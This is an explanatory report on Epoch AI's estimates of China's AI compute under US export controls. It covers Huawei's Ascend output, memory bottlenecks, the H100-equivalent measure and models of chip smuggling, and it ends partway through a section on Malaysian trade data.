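# Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese AI compute under US export controls

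## What do the export controls restrict, and how does Epoch AI measure compute?

AI compute is the total rated computing power of a set of AI chips. Companies need large amounts of it to train and run AI models, and the American chip designer Nvidia supplies more of it than anyone else. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls, rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad, to limit how much AI compute China can buy or build. It is hard to establish how much China has because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales and smugglers don't disclose theirs.

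Epoch AI publishes estimates to fill that gap. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director describes it as a nonprofit research organisation that aims to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, according to its *Support Us* page, though it also has contracts with governments and companies, including Google, whose chips are among those Epoch counts.

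Epoch AI's datasets estimate how many AI chips companies have sold and who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the sales dataset covers Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google, and every figure in it is an estimate. Epoch's formal reports, such as a long 2026 study of Huawei's chips, use this kind of data to make forecasts and comparisons. *Gradient Updates* is a less formal weekly newsletter of short, opinionated posts, whose views Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* appeared in that newsletter, so the claim in its title is its writers' argument rather than an institutional finding.

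### The parts of an AI chip and the controls on them

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device that goes into a server. In the finished device, the logic die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, supplies it with data. Both rest on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of short connections between them. The whole assembly is called a package. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. According to Epoch AI's Huawei report, Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

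The most direct control bars Nvidia and its American rival AMD from selling their best AI chips to Chinese customers. That alone would leave China free to make its own chips, so the United States also restricts what a Chinese chipmaker would need to make them.

China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print transistors onto silicon. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' chip designs), therefore builds up fine patterns through repeated exposures on older machines, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch expects the leading process at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, to fit roughly twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's through 2030.

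The controls on foundry services forbid Huawei from getting around SMIC's limits by hiring TSMC. These controls have failed on a large scale at least once. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei violated them by obtaining more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC for its Ascend AI chips. Epoch says the orders went through another company, Sophgo.

Finally, the controls target HBM. Three foreign firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate its production, and Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce it in volume. A logic die is unusable without memory beside it, so a shortage of HBM can cap the number of finished chips however many logic dies a foundry makes. Epoch considers HBM supply the tightest current limit on Huawei's output.

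Packaging is less restricted. China has long experience assembling chips and can still import many of the tools for bonding dies on top of one another. This partly explains why Huawei's long-term plans rely on stacking.

### The rules from 2019 to late 2026

The US restricted Huawei before it restricted AI chips. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which required suppliers to get a licence to sell it American technology. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

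The first rules aimed at China's AI compute as a whole came in October 2022 and covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed, which brought those versions under the rules. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the computing speed of the contemporary H200 but unusually fast memory.

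In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls. Chinese firms had expected this and stockpiled foreign memory in the preceding months.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it reversed itself and said it would grant the licences. By then Beijing had become reluctant, and Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. On 8 December 2025, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government.

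The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls within the Commerce Department, reviews applications for H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming denial. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders. Its shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before export, so H200s from TSMC's factories in Taiwan pass through the country on their way to China, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

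The US later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China let few of the chips in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

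Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation there in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

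The latest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises its main parts. Exporters now need a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a risk that controlled chips sold there will be redirected from lawful supply chains towards China. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to clear orders from chip designers that the United States has not approved.

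### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them says little about compute. Epoch therefore converts each type into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022:

$$
\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{peak rated speed of the chip}}{\text{peak rated speed of the H100}} \times \text{number of chips}
$$

Speed here is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations per second, or TFLOP/s. A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits, so both speeds in the fraction must be for the same number format. Epoch uses 8-bit speeds, and the H100 is rated at 1,979 TFLOP/s in that format. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds, using the H100's rating of 989 TFLOP/s.

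The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point format. Its 16-bit rating is about 800 TFLOP/s:

$$
\frac{800}{989} \approx 0.8
$$

The Ascend 950, its successor in 2026, does support the 8-bit format and reaches about 1,000 TFLOP/s in it:

$$
\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 0.5
$$

A million 910Cs thus come to roughly 800,000 H100e, and a million 950s to roughly 500,000. The newer 950 scores lower partly because its two logic dies are much smaller, at about 400 square millimetres each against 665 for the 910C's. Huawei probably made them smaller because small dies have a better yield (the share of manufactured parts that work) at SMIC. The switch of number format also contributes to the difference. If a 910C had to do 8-bit floating-point work at its 16-bit speed, it would manage only about 0.4 of an H100, so the 950 is faster for that work.

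American regulators use a closely related measure called "total processing performance", which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips applies below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100s. The November rule on remote access applies to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, starting at a total of 12 million. That is around 760 H100s, a small installation by current standards.

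Neither measure of speed accounts for memory, networking or software. Huawei's 950 shows how much memory can matter. It is sold in two versions with the same logic dies, but the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and logic, while the 950DT moves 4. Both count as 0.5 H100e, yet the 950DT will be much better at generating a language model's answers, because the chip must read the model from memory over and over during that stage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly objects that the H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e but is arguably better than the H100 for serving models to users.

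Networking matters because large models run on many chips at once, and chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed programmers can use. Epoch judges Huawei's software to be far less mature than Nvidia's, so a count in H100e probably overstates Huawei's compute in this respect. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which compares hardware for running models by memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch's estimates of Chinese compute still mostly use H100e.

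### What a figure counts, and how certain it is

Some of Epoch's figures count the chips a company makes or sells in one year, and others count all the chips accumulated to date. The two are easy to confuse because output has grown so fast. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accumulated AI compute at more than 15 million H100e, while Epoch's later estimate for Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is 23 million H100e. Comparing an annual figure for one country with an accumulated figure for the other would give a meaningless ratio.

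Chips are also not always used by their owners or located in their owners' countries. Epoch's ownership dataset assigns chips to the company that controls them, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. Its Chinese category covers companies based in China, wherever their chips are, though Epoch AI thinks most are in China. The category excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately, and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad from foreign owners. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes one such supplier, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia.

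US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the H200s stored there are already in China under that law, although the Chinese government has not yet allowed them into the mainland. These chips are also not in use. Epoch mostly counts a chip when its maker records the revenue, which can happen on delivery to a server assembler. The chip may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later.

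Almost every input to these estimates is uncertain, including chip prices, yields and the share of sales that went to China. Epoch therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers find plausible, calculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the inputs make the final estimate.

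Epoch AI usually reports the median, the value with half of the results above it and half below, as its headline figure. It also gives a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, meaning the researchers think there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. That probability is reliable only if they chose sensible ranges and left out nothing important. These conditions are hard to meet for smuggling, where Epoch AI works from indictments and investigative journalism.

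Two companies' estimated holdings can have overlapping intervals even if one company is ahead in every run of the simulation. This can happen when both estimates depend on how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If Nvidia sold more than Epoch thinks, both holdings go up together, and the company with the larger share may stay ahead. Epoch gives no interval for some figures because it has not built a probabilistic model for them, so the lack of a range does not mean that it is sure of the number.

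## How much AI compute does Huawei produce, and can it catch Nvidia by 2030?

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips come to roughly 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year. Epoch thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. China cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, and by the time it can make much more, Nvidia's chips will be further ahead.

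### Output in 2024 and 2025

Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales from the company's reported revenue, but for Huawei it combines counts by outside analysts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's 2024 output at about 450,000 Ascend chips, of which 400,000 were the older 910B and 50,000 were the 910C. Together they equal about 180,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

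Most estimates of the 910B count for 2024 are similar. The Chinese outlet 36kr reported 400,000, while the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both counted 450,000. The Financial Times reported 200,000, the same number Epoch AI used in its July 2025 newsletter essay on Chinese compute. The 910C count comes from SemiAnalysis alone.

Sources disagree more about Huawei's 2025 production. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while Bernstein projected 350,000 of each. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department gave a total of just 200,000 Ascend chips, which Epoch AI suspects may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, together equivalent to 530,000 Nvidia H100s (range 450,000 to 620,000). It sides with SemiAnalysis on the 910C because SemiAnalysis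 published far more detail than the others and knows the semiconductor industry better.

Much of this output relied on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo in 2024. Each 910C uses two logic dies, so the 2.9 million TSMC dies that SemiAnalysis counted would make about 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging.

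Huawei accounts for only part of China's AI chip production. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also scaling up production of their own chips, but Josh You and colleagues cover no Chinese designer other than Huawei.

### The estimate for 2026

For 2026, Venkat Somala's Huawei report for Epoch AI uses a different method. Since memory is the scarcest part, Somala works out how many chips each source of memory could support and adds up the results.

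Half of the chips are 950PRs, which don't need HBM. They probably use LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces in volume. Epoch's figure of 750,000 for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

Another 430,000 chips are 910Cs, and most of their memory comes from a stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, before the US controls on memory took effect. Epoch assumes 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, and Epoch assumes one package in five fails. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would then have used about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch adds 150,000 because it thinks Huawei also put smuggled memory into its 2025 chips and so saved part of the stockpile.

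The 950DT needs faster HBM than the stockpile contains. Epoch estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, can supply enough for 240,000 of these chips in 2026, and that smugglers can supply enough for another 80,000.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, of selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch assumes their revenue above a normal baseline came from smuggling, converts that revenue to memory at $15 a gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. It calls the result "highly speculative".

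| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with as much compute as 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei and roughly 25 times as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals, Huawei's share of compute reaches only 6%.

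About 44% of Huawei's compute in the table depends on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Huawei will have to replace most of that supply just to keep its output from falling.

Some outside evidence supports the estimate. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 large 910C systems. If each contains 384 chips, as Huawei's standard 910C system does, they hold at least 384,000 chips, well within the 650,000 910Cs that Epoch counts for 2024 and 2025. Epoch also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch's total also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

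An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed by IEEE ComSoc, gives a lower figure of up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, that would make 800,000 chips, or at most about 640,000 H100e. Huawei's output would then be just under 3% of Nvidia's.

Epoch updated the report on 24 September. Somala and Bye (2026) kept the figures of 1.5 million chips and a 25-fold gap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary published that day.

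### What Huawei could make with Chinese HBM

The 880,000 H100e is an all-sources estimate, which includes chips made with memory that Huawei may not be able to get again. Epoch AI therefore also makes a domestic-HBM estimate, which counts only chips that use HBM made in China. For 2026, that includes only the 240,000 950DTs in the table, equivalent to 120,000 H100e. By this estimate, the gap with Nvidia is nearly 200-fold instead of 25-fold.

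The 200-fold gap probably overstates how far Huawei would trail Nvidia without foreign memory. The domestic-HBM estimate leaves out the 950PR because that chip has no HBM, but its memory is probably Chinese too. Including it gives 495,000 H100e, about 46 times less than Nvidia.

To project domestic output to 2028, Epoch starts with SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month. The monthly figure was 5,000 at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects it to climb to 55,000 a year later and to 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% by 2028, because other Chinese chip designers will want more of it. It also assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. Epoch then subtracts losses from defective memory and failed packages, and divides the rest by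 the memory each chip needs.

Because production is growing so fast, the 2026 estimate depends heavily on timing. Epoch assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip, so the chips of 2026 come from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. If production rises in a straight line, that is around 100,000 wafers, whereas multiplying the year-end rate of 30,000 a month by twelve would give 360,000. Epoch says its timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter.

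Five months may be optimistic. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to go from starting a wafer at SMIC to packaging a finished Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. But that estimate is for logic wafers, which Huawei can start before the memory is ready.

By 2028, Epoch expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM, against nearly 100 million for Nvidia. It splits the gap into two factors:

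$$
\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Nvidia's usable HBM}}{\text{Huawei's usable HBM}} \times \frac{\text{Nvidia's compute per gigabyte}}{\text{Huawei's compute per gigabyte}}
$$

$$
\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad\qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100
$$

Chinese memory production grows fast enough to close most of the gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the gap in total compute only halves because Nvidia gets more and more compute from each gigabyte.

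The figure of 9 depends heavily on a chip that does not exist yet. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's main product in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, because reports suggest that Nvidia is cutting back as memory becomes scarce. Earlier reports put it at one terabyte. A one-terabyte version at the top of Epoch's speed range would have less than half as much compute per gigabyte, which would shrink the 100-fold gap to roughly 50-fold. Epoch's intervals allow for a gap as small as about 20-fold.

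The projection also assumes that HBM will remain the limit on Huawei's chip production. Estimates from SemiAnalysis suggest that logic dies won't run short first. The firm conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that Huawei could get tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it had all of that capacity. Epoch's projected 1.5 million chips for 2026 need about 3 million dies. If logic dies or packaging ran short before HBM, Huawei would make fewer chips than Epoch projects.

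Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of the year and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, still less than Nvidia will make in 2026. Some analysts expect China to start only 1.4 million memory wafers a month. This calculation is much rougher than the others, because Huawei has not published the Ascend 980's specifications and Epoch has to guess its speed and memory.

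### The gap between individual chips

Epoch AI's July 2025 newsletter reported that the gap between Western and Chinese chips was closing. Western chips were about ten times faster in 2018, but Nvidia's B200 was only three times faster than Huawei's 910C. A year later, the Huawei report put the gap at 6.75 times and projected that it would reach 17.5 times by 2027.

The two comparisons use different number formats. The essay compared 16-bit speeds (2,250 TFLOP/s for the B200 and 754 for the 910C), while the report compared 4-bit speeds (13,500 TFLOP/s for Nvidia's newer B300 and 2,000 for the Ascend 950).

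The essay's table rates the B300 at 2,500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The 950 is half as fast at 8 bits as at 4 bits, and if its speed halves again at 16 bits, it would reach about 500 TFLOP/s, making the B300 5 times as fast. The change of format would then account for less than half of the increase in the gap from 3 to 6.75 times, and the chips themselves would account for the rest.

Huawei accounts for most of that remainder. At 16 bits, Nvidia's B300 is only 11% faster than the B200, whereas Huawei's 950 would be about a third slower than the 910C. Huawei traded 16-bit speed for smaller dies and support for low-precision arithmetic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* also found that Huawei's 2026 chip would be less powerful than its best existing one. It put the gap with Nvidia at about five times, growing to seventeen times by 2027.

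Huawei's latest roadmap makes the forecast of a 17.5-fold gap with Nvidia look too high. That figure matches the ratio of the Nvidia Rubin's 35,000 TFLOP/s to the Huawei 950's 2,000. In September 2026, Huawei said that its next Ascend chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Its 4-bit speed is 4,000 TFLOP/s, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026), which would cut the gap with Rubin to about 9 times. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that a sister chip, the 960PR, will have twice the 4-bit speed previously expected. That would narrow the gap further in late 2027, if Huawei delivers.

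Somala and Bye account for Huawei's new roadmap, which they say targets a sevenfold gain over two generations, compared with fourfold in the original report. They attribute part of the gain to a design that favours low-precision arithmetic. They still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind.

A faster chip also adds little to total output while HBM is scarce. Huawei's planned 960 system has 4,096 chips and up to a petabyte of HBM, or up to about 250 gigabytes per chip. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT at 8-bit precision, but the 950DTs in Epoch's 2026 estimate use only 96 gigabytes each. Huawei would therefore get slightly less total compute, in H100e, from a fixed supply of HBM if it made 960DTs instead of 950DTs.

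### Whether peak speed is the right measure

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its logic die. Huawei's 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, half the rate of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI guesses that the 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as the B300, so the two chips may offer equal bandwidth per dollar. The B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar.

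Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on compute, but it is still far behind. Epoch redid its domestic-HBM projection by dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's. On this measure, Huawei's output is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% for compute. Applying the same method to all the chips in the 2026 table gives Huawei between 5% and 6%.

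Huawei also hasn't caught up in the bandwidth of individual chips. The July 2025 Epoch AI essay described this as possible within a generation if past trends continued. Nvidia's Rubin moves 22 terabytes a second, more than five times as much as Huawei's 950DT.

Performance in actual use can differ from either rating. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax claims its new model generates 1,589 tokens (pieces of text) per second on each 950DT. MiniMax says this matches what rival models achieve on Nvidia's GB300. But the models differ, and MiniMax designed its own to save HBM by keeping some working data on ordinary storage drives, so the result may reflect the model's design as much as the chip's performance.

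Epoch has begun to address the problem with its Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by the index, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The Huawei estimates predate the index. Using it could make Huawei look stronger against Nvidia, because the index accounts for memory and the 950DT has a lot of bandwidth for its speed. It could also make Huawei look weaker, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly and, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*, improvements in running models can be much larger than raw speed suggests.

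### Epoch's reliance on SemiAnalysis

Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for the 910C counts for 2024 and 2025, CXMT's wafer numbers, and the global HBM production figures it uses to project Nvidia's output. Its optimistic case for 2030 also extends SemiAnalysis' trend in the share of Chinese memory wafers that go to HBM. If the two organisations' estimates agree, this is therefore not independent confirmation.

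The estimate for 2025 depends on the source. Converted in the same way, Bernstein's counts come to just under 400,000 H100e, and the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips comes to at most 160,000 H100e. Both are below the bottom of Epoch's 90% interval, so the interval reflects Epoch's confidence in SemiAnalysis more than the range of published estimates.

The comparison with Nvidia is less sensitive to the assumptions used. The Council on Foreign Relations used the companies' published specifications and estimates of production capacity and also concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. If CXMT made twice as much HBM in 2028 as SemiAnalysis expects, and Huawei kept the same share of it, Huawei's domestic output would still be only about 2% of Nvidia's.

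## How much AI compute does China have in total?

China had roughly 1.9 million H100e of AI compute at the end of 2025, or 8 to 9% of the world's total. That figure is the sum of two Epoch estimates, one for chips that China bought legally or made itself and one for smuggled chips, which make up about a third of it. It excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could add another third to a half.

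### Why Epoch's published shares differ

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Google alone owned about 25%. China's share had fallen over time, even though Huawei was making more chips and had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of compute. The 5% figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and excludes smuggled ones.

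The AI Chip Imports dataset, which Epoch launched in October 2026, gives a figure about twice as high. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI compute made since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. The dataset relies on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and then have to cross a border. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number. If 18% of the chips provide 10% of the compute, the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

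Location explains some of the difference between 5% and 10%, though the direction of its effect is unclear. TrendForce (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud opened its third data centre in Malaysia in July 2025. Any AI chips there belong to a Chinese company, but customs records would place them in Malaysia. Timing doesn't explain the difference. The imports data run into 2026, but the American share rose to 78% in the first half of that year, which leaves little room for China's share to have grown.

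Smuggling may explain more, though it is unclear how much smuggling the 10% includes. Customs records include a smuggled chip only if someone declares it when it enters China. An estimate based on exports from Taiwan would assign the same chip to whichever country the paperwork named.

An older Epoch figure, about 15% in 2025, is China's share of the capacity of known AI supercomputers. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's supercomputer data up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. China's true share could still be higher or lower than 15%, since the data also miss systems in other countries. The newer datasets start from chip sales and shipments, so they don't depend on locating individual data centers.

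### How Epoch estimates smuggling

In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimated how much compute had been smuggled into China. She estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving lawful supply chains and once from chips reaching buyers in China, since a smuggled chip has to do both.

The diversion side starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the compute:

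- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e, through a front company.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e.

The remaining cases are much smaller, down to a college student with six chips.

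Juniewicz then adjusts this total in both directions:

$$
\text{smuggled compute} \approx \frac{\text{alleged compute} \times \text{share that is accurate and reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling that anyone detects}}
$$

The model lowers the total because reports may be inaccurate and some chips may not have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, but alleges that most of the front company's orders went there, so the model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Supermicro. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is journalism rather than an indictment, the model allows for no chips having reached China. It also applies a general discount that assumes a median accuracy of 80%.

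Adjusting for the detection rate raises the total again, by much more. Epoch has no direct measurement of this rate, so it draws on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Its median estimate for chip smuggling is about 25%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

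The result is a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying 530,000 by the median detection rate of 25% suggests that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged cases remain after the discounts. This is rough, since medians don't multiply exactly, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to the detection rate. With the same 130,000, a 10% rate would give 1.3 million H100e and an 80% rate would give about 160,000.

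The report puts the upper end of the detection rate at 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. Using 60% raises the result of the rough calculation from 160,000 to about 220,000, which affects the bottom of the range but hardly changes the median. Epoch also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. The diversion estimate alone supports this less strongly, because its interval extends well below 300,000.

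C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, offers some support for a low detection rate. It examined six months of government records, found a consistent pattern of chips moving through Southeast Asia, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. This is good evidence that many chips go undetected, but not enough to tell whether the detection rate is 10% or 60%.

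The resale side works from the Chinese grey market, where selling the chips is legal:

$$
\text{smuggled chips} \approx \frac{\text{number of sellers} \times \text{chips per seller}}{\text{share of smuggled chips that go through sellers}}
$$

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers of smuggled chips and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumes each seller moves between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20, it allows for rates of up to 40,000 a year, because the Financial Times found that one company had sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and scales up the total to include the rest.

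The middle values of the 2024 ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which multiply to 120,000 chips. The model's typical result is higher because a few very large sellers can greatly raise the total. Converted to compute, the resale estimate for the two years has a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch averages the estimates from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because its cases involve specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval because a very high draw on one side is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw on the other. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that errors in the two estimates are independent, and some of their evidence overlaps. For example, the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may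 include some that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent either. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure as the starting point for its estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025. For the resale side of its estimate, Epoch took its 2024 seller counts and its usual range of chips per seller from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical seller, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

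Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes newer chips. It counts 23% more chips (466,000 versus 378,000) but 47% more compute. In Epoch's model, about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### The Malaysian trade data

In September 2026 Epoch published a check based on trade records rather than indictments or seller counts. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

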